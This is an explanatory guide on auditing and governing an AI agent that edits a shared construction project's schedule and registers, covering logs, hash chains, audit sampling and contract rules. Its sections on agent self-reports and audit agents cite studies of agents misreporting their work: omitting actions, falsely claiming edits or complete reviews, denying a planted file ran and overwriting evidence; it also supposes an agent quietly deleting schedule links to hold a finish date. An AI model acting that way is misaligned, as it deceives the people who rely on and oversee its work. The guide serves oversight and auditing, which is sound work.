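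According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, *The SCL Delay and Disruption Protocol 2nd Edition February 2017*, the second edition of the protocol discourages parties from waiting to see how a delay turns out before they assess it, and gives fuller guidance on keeping records. Early assessment depends on a schedule that was sound at the time of the delaying event. In time impact analysis, one common method, an analyst takes the schedule as it stood just before the event, adds the event and recalculates.

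Suppose the hospital closes the plant room for three days while the units are going in, which lengthens C from 16 days to 19. With the link in place, the finish moves from day 31 to day 34, and the contractor can show a delay of three days. Without the link, C finishes on day 29 and the project still finishes on day 30, so the calculation shows no delay, and the change made by the contractor's own agent would have weakened the contractor's claim.

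A planner can restore a deleted link months later, but the client may then suspect that the contractor changed the schedule to support its claim. The project should therefore keep every accepted update as a complete file that the scheduling software can recalculate, along with the list of changes, reasons and sources. A PDF of the bar chart isn't enough, because it may show the dates without the links that produced them. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* page says transparency of information and method is central to preventing and resolving disputes. An agent's unexplained edit reduces that transparency even when the edit is correct.

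### How well AI systems handle schedules

Nobody appears to have published a study of AI agents editing a live schedule that several firms share, so there is no measured error rate for this work. The closest studies cover simpler tasks, and their results depend heavily on whether the model calculates the dates itself or uses a program to do it.

In January 2024, Antoniadis gave a network of five activities to several AI tools, which are now old (*A critique of AI tool errors in Critical Path Analysis theory*, 2024). The correct project duration was 18 days, with seven days of float on one activity. An assistant from the Project Management Institute gave 14 days and put float on the last activity, which can't have any in this network. Some of the other errors he lists are only different ways of counting days, such as starting from day 0.

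Some newer models do much better on problems of this kind. Zouaghi (2026), in *Can AI Be Trusted With Schedule Analysis?*, compared 15 models without tools against a scheduling program on critical paths, float, links and progress updates. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest at 0.95, ChatGPT-5.5 scored 0.83, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.59, and several smaller models scored below 0.25. The source is one practitioner's forum post, which doesn't include the test questions. Zouaghi advises against relying on a chatbot's schedule figures without checking them in a scheduling program.

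Building a whole schedule without tools is much harder. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) gave 13 models 1,132 problems in plain language. The closest to construction were 400 projects whose linked activities had fixed durations and shared a limited supply of resources. A schedule counted as valid only if it broke none of the rules.

| Difficulty | Valid schedules, GPT-5.5 | Average of 13 models |
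|---|---|---|
| Easy | 57% | 10.9% |
| Medium | 23% | 2.6% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.3% |

Listing the same rules in a different order also changed how often five of the 13 models broke them, by more than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 was not one of the five.

A model can instead write a program that calculates the schedule. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, tested this with three models on six factory and warehouse problems. When they simply asked a model for the program, 14.8% of the programs ran and gave the right answer at the first attempt. This rose to 59.3% when several agents shared the work and looked up the software's documentation. Of the 104 programs that failed across all the set-ups, 89 stopped with an error or gave unusable output. At most, the other 15 could have misled a user, which is the kind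 of failure a project would have to worry about.

The best results come from a test in which the agent edited the entries and existing software did the calculation. Grumbach and Görlitz (2026), in *APEX*, connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to their company's scheduling system. The factory was invented and small, with six jobs of two steps each. The agent received eight requests, three times each, such as taking a machine out of service, fixing one step to a set time, or comparing two scenarios. A separate program then checked that:

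- the agent had made the requested change
- unrelated entries and the baseline were the same as before
- the new schedule was physically possible
- the agent's answer to the planner was right, where the request called for one.

All 24 sessions passed, but they covered only eight requests, each repeated three times, which is weaker evidence than 24 different requests. Even 24 independent passes would rule out only failure rates above about 12%, with 95% confidence. Grumbach and Görlitz also knew the requests when they wrote the agent's guidance, and they did not test ambiguous or conflicting instructions, such as "Keep the finish on day 30."

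Most studies with real construction material have not focused on how to check an agent's schedule changes. *CONSTRUCTA* (2025) used 4,340 activities from semiconductor plants to test whether language models could help plan the work. *AI-Driven 4D BIM* reports that a pilot cut the time for one round of schedule changes by 76.3%. Faster revisions give the planner more of them to check, and the paper also warns that language models give inconsistent answers about construction sequence.

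The contractor should therefore let its planning program calculate every date and limit the agent to proposing entries. Before the agent changes the live schedule, the contractor can run the APEX study's four checks on a copy of that schedule. The test should include requests that can't be met, such as a longer installation with the same finish date. In that case, the agent should change only the duration and report that the finish has moved to day 31. If it deletes a link or imposes a fixed date to keep the finish at day 30, the contractor should block it from editing links, constraints and calendars, and have the planner enter those changes by hand.

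## Logging changes and auditing the log

Some wrong changes will get past the tests, permissions and reviewers. Months later, somebody has to work out what happened from the records, and that person may work for another firm or have joined the project after the change was made. A log is good enough if that person can reconstruct the change without asking anyone. An audit checks whether the log is complete and whether the changes in it were right.

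### What an entry should contain

Suppose the agent's mistake about the air-handling units passed review in April, and the supplier disputes the installation date in September. The table shows a full log entry for the agent's change.

| Field | Entry | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Task board, task 212, *Install air-handling units*, field "Date" | To find the record |
| Old value | 30 April | To undo the change |
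| New value | 14 May | To see whether anyone has changed the date since |
| Time | Tuesday 20 April 2027, 16:04:12, UTC+1 | To put it in order with changes on other platforms |
| Agent | Contractor minutes agent, configuration 12 | To know which tools and standing instructions it had |
| Model version | Vendor's release of 2 March 2027 | To find other changes made with the same model |
| Instruction | "Update the board from today's minutes" | To judge whether the change was part of the task |
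| Authoriser | Contractor's site manager | To know who answers for it |
| Source relied on | Minutes of 20 April, version 2, item 4: "Air-handling units will arrive two weeks late" | To check the new value |
| Approval | Contractor's planner, 16:03:40, for this exact diff | To know who checked it, and what they saw |
| Run and call | Run 0420-3, call 3 | To find the step in the agent trace |

The error is visible from this entry alone, because the source is about the units arriving and the task is about installing them. The search that led to it is call 2 in the same run's trace.

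The log entry should include the source's version number, because somebody may correct the minutes later. When a rule starts the agent at six in the morning and nobody is present, the entry should name the person who approved the rule as the authoriser. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue for something similar at AI laboratories. They want a named person recorded for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out, before anyone acts on it. Nobody has tested the proposal, but a project could adopt it with little effort.

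The run and call numbers link the change history to the agent trace. Without them, an auditor has to match the two by item, time and value, which becomes guesswork if the agent wrote to the same field twice within a minute. If the platform has no field for these numbers, the program that carries out the tool call can add them in a comment. The model shouldn't write them itself, because it could get them wrong.

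Platforms record only some of these fields. Microsoft's list for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, and for other AI applications includes the names and versions of the agent and the model. It also includes each file or message the application used, the kind of access, such as read or modify, and whether the access succeeded. But the common fields identify the prompt and the response by number and don't include their text, or any old or new values. An auditor would have to get the values from the version history and the prompt from the chat record.

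Notion's *Audit log events* covers edits to pages and their properties. It also covers accepted and rejected suggested edits, which gives an auditor some record of approvals. Notion logs when somebody creates or publishes a custom agent, but none of its page, database or workspace events marks the start or end of an agent's run. The log could therefore show that an agent edited the risk register at 16:04, but only the operator's own trace could show which run the edit belonged to.

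### Where platform logs have failed

An action may have happened even if the log has no entry for it. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, noticed that when Copilot summarised a file, the audit log sometimes did not name it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, this could happen by accident, and another researcher had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft classified the problem as important and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It told Korman it had no plans to inform customers.

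Pistachio sells security products and benefits from the attention, but an independent publication, Office 365 for IT Pros, also retested the problem. Its article *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a single test after the fix, in which Copilot was asked for a summary and the files appeared in the audit record. The fix can't restore missing entries, so an auditor shouldn't treat a log from before 18 August 2025 as a full list of what Copilot read. The gap concerned reads, which matter when an auditor wants to know which source an agent relied on.

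*Rovo Audit log* (AX-2026), a request in Atlassian's issue tracker, reports that events such as starting a Rovo chat are "not consistently captured" in the organisation's audit log. In May 2026 the request had no one assigned to it. It concerns who used Rovo and when, so Rovo's edits could still appear in a task's own history.

The other problem, ROVO-1071, is a false report of failure. Atlassian's *Automation audit log incorrectly reports "Agent invocation failed"* describes automation rules in which the agent finished, the rule made every edit, and the task's history showed the edits. The automation log still recorded a failure, and the rule's owner got a failure notice. Somebody who believes the notice may run the rule again and create every task twice. Busy customers can get dozens of these notices a day and have to check each one by hand, so they may start to ignore notices of real failures.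 Atlassian still listed the bug as unresolved in August 2026, with no workaround.

These three cases can't show how often logs fail, but a project can test its own. The contractor uses the agent to perform 20 known actions in a copy of the project, including reads, edits, a deletion and a save that the platform should refuse. Someone else then looks for all 20 in the change history and the audit log. If the reads are missing, the parties can't use the log to find out what the agent read. They should repeat the test after major platform updates, because a vendor can break or repair logging without telling its customers.

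**Entries also expire.** Microsoft keeps its logs of interactions with other companies' AI applications for 180 days. An administrator has to turn these logs on, and Microsoft charges by the number of records. Logs for Microsoft's own Copilots and for agents that customers build in its Copilot Studio come with the standard audit service at no extra charge. Notion permanently deletes pages after 30 days in the trash, unless a customer on the Enterprise plan sets a different period. An audit entry for an edit is much less useful once the edited page is gone.

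A hospital extension can take two years. If the supplier questions in month 14 a change made in month 3, a log that keeps entries for 180 days will have deleted the record about five months earlier. The client should export the entries every month to storage that the contractor can't edit, and open each export to check that it is readable. Before the project starts, the parties also need to ask which logs their plan includes and whether all four firms can get copies.

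### Why the agent must not write the only log

An agent could keep its own log by describing each change as it makes it. This takes little effort, and the comments that the hospital's agent adds to tasks are useful pointers. However, there is good evidence that agents' own accounts are incomplete.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the software's record of their tool calls in 5,851 real programming sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of the omitted actions were probably routine, such as opening a file, and a summary should be short. But the reports were no more complete in sessions that people later had to correct. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what the agent had done.

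Agents' reports can also be false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described online, found 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misstated its own actions. In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files, and the user later found that it hadn't updated one of them. People post about failures rather than ordinary runs, so the percentage isn't a rate per run.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes a security experiment in which agents unknowingly ran a planted file in 62 trials. They showed some awareness of the risk in 46 of those trials but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. One agent denied that the file had ever run, although independent records showed that it had run 19 times.

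The log should come from the platform, or from a separate program that passes the agent's tool calls to the platform. Either can record each call and the platform's response directly, without asking the model what happened. The agent's account should not have permission to edit or delete log entries.

### Hash chains

Whoever administers the log could still alter it afterwards, but a hash chain can expose the change. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. Changing even one character of the text changes the string, and there is no known practical way to write a different text that produces the same string.

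*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks whether agents may carry out their tool calls and records every decision in such a chain. With *c* for an entry's content, *n* for its number and *H* for the hash function, each new entry gets the hash

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *c*ₙ).

Each hash in the log depends on the one before it. To verify the log, a program recalculates every hash from the first entry onwards and reports the first that doesn't match. The program can distinguish a missing entry number from altered content.

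Suppose the change to task 212 is entry 118, and somebody later replaces "site manager" with "supplier" as the authoriser:

1. The content of entry 118 no longer matches its hash, so the check fails there.
2. If the person also replaces that hash, the check fails at entry 119, whose hash was calculated from the old one.
3. If the person recalculates every hash to the end of the log, the whole chain passes.

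A program can do step 3 in seconds, so the chain gives little protection against the people who run the log unless somebody else holds a recent hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also warns that an append-only log kept by the operator doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. In the hospital project, the contractor's logging program could email the client the number and hash of the latest entry every evening. If anyone later rewrote entry 118, the recomputed hash would differ from the one in the client's inbox.

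| What went wrong | Chain alone | Chain, with the latest hash sent to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits an old entry and nothing else | Exposed | Exposed |
| Somebody edits an old entry and recalculates all later hashes | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Somebody cuts off the last 20 entries | Not exposed | Exposed, if the client received a hash after those entries |
| The software never logged a change | Not exposed | Not exposed |
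| The entry named the wrong person from the start | Not exposed | Not exposed |

With a daily email, somebody could still alter up to a day's entries before the client receives the hash. An hourly email would reduce that to an hour's entries. More frequent emails won't help with the last two rows, because a chain protects whatever the software wrote, including its errors and omissions. To find those, an auditor has to compare the log with other evidence.

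### Comparing snapshots, history and trace

The client already holds the project's backup copies, so it can run this comparison every month without relying on the contractor's account. It needs snapshots from the start and end of the month, the change history between them, and the traces of all agent runs.

1. A program compares the snapshots field by field. In this example, 412 fields differ.
2. For each of these fields, the program starts with the old value and applies the changes in the history in order. For 405 fields, it arrives at the value in the new snapshot. The other 7 contain changes that nobody logged.
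3. The program lists every write in the agent traces, 260 in all, and looks for each in the change history by run and call number. It finds 251 with the right item and value, which leaves 9 to explain.
4. It also searches in the other direction, for changes under the agent's name that appear in no trace. These could mean that the contractor has withheld a trace or that somebody else has used the agent's token.
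5. A person investigates everything the program couldn't match.

The 7 unlogged changes may be harmless. An administrator might have imported a spreadsheet in a way that bypasses the history, or the platform might have recalculated a total. The program should leave out fields once somebody has confirmed that they are calculated. If one of the 7 is a condition missing from the decision log, the client should restore the old text and find out how the change happened.

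For the 9 writes without a match, the auditor reads the platform's response to each tool call. A version check may have rejected some of the saves, which would leave the record intact, but the agent may have told the site manager it had made the change. The agent may also have sent a request twice after a lost connection, or written to the wrong project. If the response confirms the save but the history has no entry, the platform's log is faulty.

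Subtracting 251 from 405 doesn't give the number of changes people made, because 251 is a count of writes and 405 is a count of fields. An agent can write to one field several times.

Snapshots also miss any change that somebody reversed before the second copy. If the agent moves a delivery to 14 May at 10:00 and moves it back at 15:00, the two snapshots match, but the supplier may have cancelled a lorry at noon. Agents can remove evidence of their changes this way without intending to hide it. In 10 of the 62 trials in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, the agent had deleted or overwritten the evidence, so the final state of the workspace no longer showed what had happened. The researchers could tell only because a separate file history had recorded every step.

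Comparing consecutive log entries for the same field can also reveal some unlogged changes. The old value in each entry should match the new value in the entry before it. If one entry changes a date from 30 April to 14 May and the next changes it from 21 May to 28 May, the date moved from 14 to 21 May in between without being logged. This check would miss two unlogged changes that cancel each other out.

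### How many changes to check

A change can match in all three records and still be wrong, as the entry for task 212 shows. The auditor therefore has to compare a sample of the changes with their sources.

If a share *p* of the changes is wrong, a random change is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random changes are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one error, that probability has to be 5% or less:

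(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.02, this gives 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 changes.

| Share of changes that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The formula assumes a very large number of changes. The hospital's agent made only 251 confirmed writes that month, and 2% of those is five. Because the auditor never draws the same write twice, a sample of 113 is enough for a 95% chance of including at least one of the five.

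A more serious assumption is that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues caught only about 40% of errors. If an auditor also catches 40%, a true error rate of 2% looks like 0.8%, and the sample has to grow from 149 to 373 changes. Giving the auditor more time and the exact source passage for each change is probably less work than checking the larger sample.

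If all 149 changes are right, and the auditor would have noticed any error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, though it may not be zero. If one is wrong, that limit rises to just over 3%. The auditor should then check every other change from the same run, and every change of the same kind, before deciding whether the agent can keep its write access.

The client should draw the sample with a random number generator after the month has ended. If the contractor chose the changes, or knew in advance which ones the client would check, the result would prove little. High-consequence changes, such as those to the contingency register, need a full check outside the sample, and so do the 7 unlogged changes, because a sample drawn from the log cannot include them.

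### Audit agents

The client might use another AI agent for some of this reading. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific research that saves every step and has audit agents that search the saved steps and answer questions about them. In one test, the researchers took 50 claims from the system's results, exaggerated the findings in 25 of them, and asked an audit agent to find the false ones. They ran the test with five different selections of claims.

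They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of false claims that the agent found with the share of its accusations that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the audit agent scored 0.965 with the full trace and 0.268 with only the final report. This is strong evidence for keeping traces, although the team tested its own system and used research data, not project records.

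The score would also look less impressive in a normal month, because half of the claims in the test were false and errors in project changes are usually rarer. Suppose an audit agent flags 96.5% of wrong changes and 3.5% of correct ones, which would produce the same score in the test. Among 1,000 project changes with 20 errors, it would flag about 19 of the errors and 34 correct changes. Checking 53 changes is still much less work than checking 1,000, but most of the flagged changes would be correct.

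How a trace is organised also affects whether auditors catch errors. When the auditors examined another research system's records, only three of six noticed that the system had raised a figure from 44.3% to 58.7% in its report. The summary they found only referred to another file for the true figure. A log entry that quotes its source directly avoids this problem.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. The four who had an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25. The difference is large, but the sample is too small to tell how much an audit agent would help a construction client.

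An audit agent may also skip part of the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five tasks that required reviewing a set of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file.

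The client can check whether the audit agent skipped any log entries by having a program compare the entries assigned to the agent with those its tool calls show it opened. Giving the agent one entry at a time also makes it harder to skip any.

Audit agents can be too generous when they judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked their own model-based method by hand on 99 claims that agents had made about their work. A person rejected 63 as unsupported by the record, and the model had accepted 37 of those 63. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model-based method. For the hospital project, it makes sense to have an ordinary program match fields and numbers, the audit agent find the relevant passages, and a person decide whether a change was right. That person should also check some of the changes that the audit agent accepted.

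### Run recorders

A run recorder saves an agent's model calls, tool calls and results in one file. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes one that also signs and timestamps the file so that others can detect alterations. The developer ran the tests but also reported the failures they uncovered, which makes the results more useful than most product descriptions.

In the test, the verification detected all three kinds of tampering: changing a field, removing the signature and altering the timestamp. The recorder also captured all 130 expected model calls and all 430 expected calls to MCP tools. But whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check would reveal it, so the contractor in the hospital project shouldn't hold the only key.

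An earlier version of the recorder captured no network calls, file changes or human approvals in any run, and it showed no error message. The developer noticed only after comparing the recordings with a list of what each run should have produced. After the repair, recordings contained on average 65% of the kinds of evidence on the list. The list included some kinds that the recorder can't capture yet, so the missing 35% doesn't mean that 35% of events were lost. In a separate test, a server confirmed 41,774 uploads as successful and saved the recordings, but wrote nothing to its index because the index database had no tables. A message that recording has succeeded is therefore weak evidence that a log is complete.

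According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's October 2026 technical report on *NovaFabric*, the agent keeps working by default when the recorder has an error, so some of its actions may go unrecorded. That suits a researcher who doesn't want to lose a long run. For an agent that edits shared registers, the contractor should instead block all writes while the recorder is down but still allow reads. A recorder fault would then delay updates to the board, which is usually easier to fix than a month of unrecorded changes.

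Some recorders can replay a run, which helps an auditor see what led to a mistake. In the version that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested, a replay used the saved model responses but sent the tool calls to the live systems again. Replaying the hospital agent's run could have changed the board a second time. Later versions can use saved results for some tools, but the developer hasn't repeated the evaluation. Auditors should replay runs only in a copy of the project, with a token that doesn't work on the live project.

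### Privacy and storage

A full trace contains everything the agent read and wrote, which may include staff names, prices or a private remark in a meeting transcript. If all four firms could read the contractor's traces, they might learn things the contractor's permissions were designed to keep from them.

Detailed logs can also create legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows an assistant opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if the assistant opened them only briefly during a search. The contractor can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent may read, which also keeps the log smaller. Deleting logs after a dispute has begun could harm the contractor's case far more than keeping them would.

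Shi and DiFranzo argue that one trace can't serve every audience, and they recommend separate views joined by a shared action identifier. For the hospital project, these might be:

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| All four firms | The log entry for every change to the shared space, with a contact for corrections |
| Contractor's site manager and planner | Full traces of the contractor's agent |
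| Client's auditor | Full traces for sampled runs and unexplained changes |
| A firm that disputes a change | The part of the trace that concerns it, after the auditor has removed unrelated material |

The contact matters because a log doesn't correct anything by itself. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and documents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, but only two clearly described how to recover from a bad action, and only one described how an affected person could challenge it.

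Storage space is unlikely to be a reason to keep less in the log. Recordings in the NovaFabric tests averaged 76 KB per run. At that size, an agent that runs 50 times a day, 250 days a year, would produce just under 1 GB a year. Traces that include whole drawings would be much larger, but a log entry can refer to a specific version of a drawing instead of including a copy, as long as the project keeps that version.

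The parties can therefore set retention periods mainly by purpose. They might keep the short log entries until nobody can bring a claim about the project, and full traces for a year, or longer for any run under dispute. If a full trace is deleted after a year, the cause of an error discovered after 18 months may remain unknown. Legal duties to keep logs can also set a minimum period.

Deleting old content from a hash chain normally breaks the chain, but *aiAuthZ* avoids this by having each entry's hash cover a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. When the retention period ends, the software erases the content, keeps the entry and its fingerprint, and logs the erasure. The chain still passes its integrity check, and an auditor can still see that an agent made a decision and what the outcome was. Somebody could guess a short erased value, such as a name, by calculating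 the fingerprints of likely names and comparing them with the stored one. Adding a random string to the value before calculating its fingerprint prevents this if the software erases the string along with the content.

Automatic redaction removes passwords and other secrets from a trace before anyone shares it, but it can also remove useful information. NovaFabric's rules removed all 14 kinds of planted password and key, but an earlier version also destroyed three of nine harmless strings. One was a run identifier, which an auditor needs to match a trace to the change history. The contractor should also test the redaction on a few sample traces and check that the run and call numbers are still there.

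## Agreeing the rules between the parties

An audit depends on records that different firms hold. A company director could order every department to hand over its records, but nobody has that authority over all four firms on the hospital project. Qian and colleagues point out that firms in this position need mutual agreement, a policy fixed in advance, or an arbiter they have all accepted.

The agent's edits can also change what the firms owe each other. If the contractor's agent enters a delivery date two weeks later than the agreed one, a supplier that owes damages for lateness may appear to be on time, while an earlier date can make a punctual supplier look late. The firms should agree what contractual effect such an edit has before they give the agent access, because once a dispute has begun, each will know which answer favours it.

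Construction contracts usually bind two firms at a time. Suppose the client has separate contracts with the designer and the contractor, and the contractor has a third with the supplier. The designer may be unable to enforce a promise about the agent that the contractor made to the client, because the designer has no contract with the contractor. The UK Department for Education's *Project’s Information Protocol*, published in January 2026 for school and college buildings, addresses this problem for project information in general by requiring both sides to put substantially the same terms into every other contract under which somebody prepares or provides such information. RICS, the professional body for surveyors, notes in its construction journal that a multi-party contract needs an extra clause on how the protocol applies between the parties. The hospital project could likewise attach its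 rules on agents to all three contracts.

### Document states and the limit of write access

ISO 19650 is an international standard for managing information about buildings. Its first part, *Organization and digitization of information about buildings and civil engineering works* (2018), describes four states for a document. The last column below shows the limits the hospital project could set on agents.

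| State | Use | How it moves on | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in progress | The team that produces it is still changing it | The team checks, reviews and approves it | Its own firm's agent may edit |
| Shared | Other teams coordinate with it or comment on it | The team's lead firm authorises it and the client accepts it | Read and propose changes |
| Published | Firms build, buy and agree costs from it | A newer version replaces it | Read |
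| Archived | It shows what the firms shared and published | It stays as it is | Read, for audits |

Write access to a document would therefore end when its team shares it. BIMcollab, which sells software for managing building models, says shared files can usually be opened but not edited, so some platforms may already enforce this limit. If the contractor's agent finds a wrong width in a shared door drawing, it reports the error, and the designer corrects the drawing and shares a new version. This may take a day instead of a minute, but the version that other firms worked from stays unchanged.

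The limit also has to cover the labels on a document. According to the UK BIM Framework's *ISO 19650 Guidance C* (2022), a status code shows what people may use a document for. Code S3 means it is suitable only for review and comment, so nobody should order materials or build from it. Revision numbers start with P for preliminary documents and C for published, contractual ones. An agent that can edit these fields could make a draft look contractual without changing its text. Firms often retype the codes when they move a document between platforms. If they give that job to an agent, a program should compare the codes on the two platforms afterwards.

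Approval should remain with people. The standard defines an actor as a person, organisation or organisational unit involved in a construction process, so an agent can prepare a document for acceptance but shouldn't accept it. A program can help with the checks. The UK BIM Framework's *ISO 19650 Guidance 4* (2023) lists six criteria for information quality, with examples of errors such as missing values, a misread date format or a room whose name changes between versions. A wrong delivery date would still meet all six criteria if it were plausible and the same in every document.

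The states suit drawings better than task boards or registers. CDBB's *Guidance Part 1* (2019), from a British centre for digital construction, recommends dividing project information into separate units so that firms can work at the same time without overwriting each other. This works when each unit has one author, but all four firms write to the hospital's task board, so the parties have to set access to it field by field. They can also publish a fixed copy of important lists, for example every Friday, so that everyone knows which dates to rely on.

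A draft revision of the standard adds a fifth state, "submitted", between shared and published. *ISO/DIS 19650-1:2026* (2026), a practitioner's comparison of the two versions on shelidon.it, explains that this state covers documents sent to the client but not yet accepted. A platform could use the state to block an agent from changing a document while the client is reading it. According to AODocs, a document-management company, ISO decided in August 2026 to hold another ballot on the draft, so publication in 2027 is uncertain. Contracts signed now should cite the 2018 edition by its year.

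### Which copy governs, and who must consent

Many contracts already rank their documents, but this doesn't settle which of two delivery dates is right. Under the Department for Education's terms, a firm that notices a conflict in project information follows the procedure in the contract. If there is none, it notifies the other side, and they try to agree on a correction and then hold a meeting. That process is reasonable when two drawings clash during design, but too slow when a supplier has to decide in the evening whether a lorry leaves the next morning.

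For each kind of fact, the parties should name the copy that governs when copies differ. They shouldn't let the newest entry govern, because an agent that saved a wrong date would immediately override the correct one.

Consent matters for any change that could make another firm lose money or a legal right. Dates are difficult because the same field is often used for both contract dates and forecasts. "14 May" on a task may be the day the supplier promised or the day somebody now expects the lorry. If the two have separate fields, the agent can update the forecast freely and needs consent only to change the contract date.

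Silence shouldn't count as consent. An agent could send 30 requests on a Friday afternoon, and some would go through because nobody had time to read them. Agents shouldn't be able to consent to each other's requests either. If the supplier's agent automatically accepted proposals from the contractor's agent, the two agents could change the terms of a sale without anyone at either firm knowing.

### Errors, stops and traces

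A duty to report errors needs a deadline, because other firms keep acting on a wrong entry until they hear about it. The notice should list everything else the agent changed in the same run. The parties should also agree that a notice isn't an admission of fault, or a firm may wait for its lawyers before warning anyone.

The right to stop an agent is of little use if nobody has tested it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about AI laboratories, call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They also cite the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. On the hospital project, the parties could let a named person at each firm have the agent suspended at once, and the administrator could test and time this before the agent starts work. A supplier in a dispute with a contractor might misuse this right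 to slow the contractor down. Limiting each stop to a short period, after which the client decides whether it continues, would reduce that risk without making people hesitate in an emergency.

Access to traces needs its own clause. Under the Department for Education's protocol, a firm has reasonable access to the shared environment for as long as it is liable for its work. This right may not cover the traces of the contractor's agent, because the contractor keeps them on its own systems. The parties also need to agree what happens if the contractor can't produce a trace. They could accept the other firm's account of the change unless other evidence disproves it, which would give the contractor a good reason to look after its traces.

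MPUG warns that once somebody connects an agent, project data reaches systems that the project's administrators don't control. The supplier's prices could end up with an AI company the supplier has never dealt with. Before connecting the agent, the contractor should tell the other firms which companies will process their data, and those firms should list which data must not leave the shared space.

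The log has to be kept after the project ends, and often after the platform subscription ends. In England, a firm generally has six years to sue for breach of an ordinary contract and twelve if the contract is a deed. The department's protocol makes the client responsible for preserving the archived information for a period the parties specify. It makes sense for the client to keep the log too, because a hospital will probably still exist in twelve years, while the contractor or its AI vendor may not.

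### A one-page rule, tested on a dispute

MPUG recommends a one-page rule on who may connect an agent, where it may work, what it may create or edit, and what is off limits. This rule covers the needs of one organisation. A version for the four firms might read as follows.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Governing copy | The signed delivery list governs delivery dates. Published drawings, the decision log and the baseline govern their own subjects. The task board is for information only. |
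| Write access | Only the contractor's minutes agent may write. It may create tasks, change their status and forecast dates, and add entries to the decision log. |
| Consent | A change to a contract date, price, scope or approval takes effect only when a named person at each affected firm has agreed in writing. |
| Errors | A firm that finds a wrong change tells the others within four working hours. |
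| Stop | A named person at any firm can have the agent suspended at once. After one working day, the client decides whether it resumes. |
| Traces | The operator gives the client's auditor the relevant trace within five working days. If it can't, the other firm's account stands unless evidence disproves it. |
| Retention | The client keeps the log and all governing copies for twelve years after completion. The operator keeps traces for one year, or until any dispute about them ends. |
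| Costs | The operator pays the reasonable cost of finding and correcting its agent's wrong changes. |

Suppose the supplier has to deliver a second batch of air-handling units on Monday 7 June 2027 and owes £1,000 for each day it is late. The dispute develops like this:

1. On 25 May the supplier tells the weekly meeting that the units will be two weeks late, or one week late if its factory works overtime.
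2. The agent should enter a forecast on the board. An administrator has given it access to the delivery list by mistake, and it replaces 7 June with 21 June there.
3. The supplier sees the new date, assumes that the contractor has agreed to it, and cancels the overtime.
4. The units arrive on 21 June, and the contractor claims £14,000 for 14 days.

Without a rule, the supplier can point to an entry that the contractor's own agent made, and the contractor can reply that the agent only recorded a forecast. Under the draft rule, the contract date is still 7 June because nobody agreed in writing to change it, so the supplier owes the full £14,000.

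That answer is clear but not obviously fair. With overtime, the units would have arrived on 14 June, so £7,000 of the contractor's claim is for a week of delay that its own agent helped to cause. The rule also needs to bar an operator from claiming for a loss that its agent's wrong change caused while another firm reasonably relied on that change. This reduces the claim to £7,000.

The contractor would then argue that the supplier's reliance wasn't reasonable, since the supplier knew that a new date needed its own written consent, which it hadn't given. To reduce such arguments, the delivery list could show who consented to each date. If no names appeared beside 21 June, the supplier should have telephoned to check, and it owes £14,000. If the agent had entered the names of two people with authority to agree as well as the date, the supplier has a much better case for paying £7,000.

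A lawyer should check the agents' rule against each contract's own procedure for changes. If the two conflict, the contract's order of precedence may rank the agents' rule below that procedure.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and to allow effective human oversight. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A system is high-risk if it serves a use listed in the Act, or if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. An agent that updates a task board usually meets neither condition. But the listed uses include allocating work according to people's behaviour or personal traits and monitoring their performance, so an agent that assigned tasks to workers based on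 how fast they had finished earlier ones could count as high-risk.

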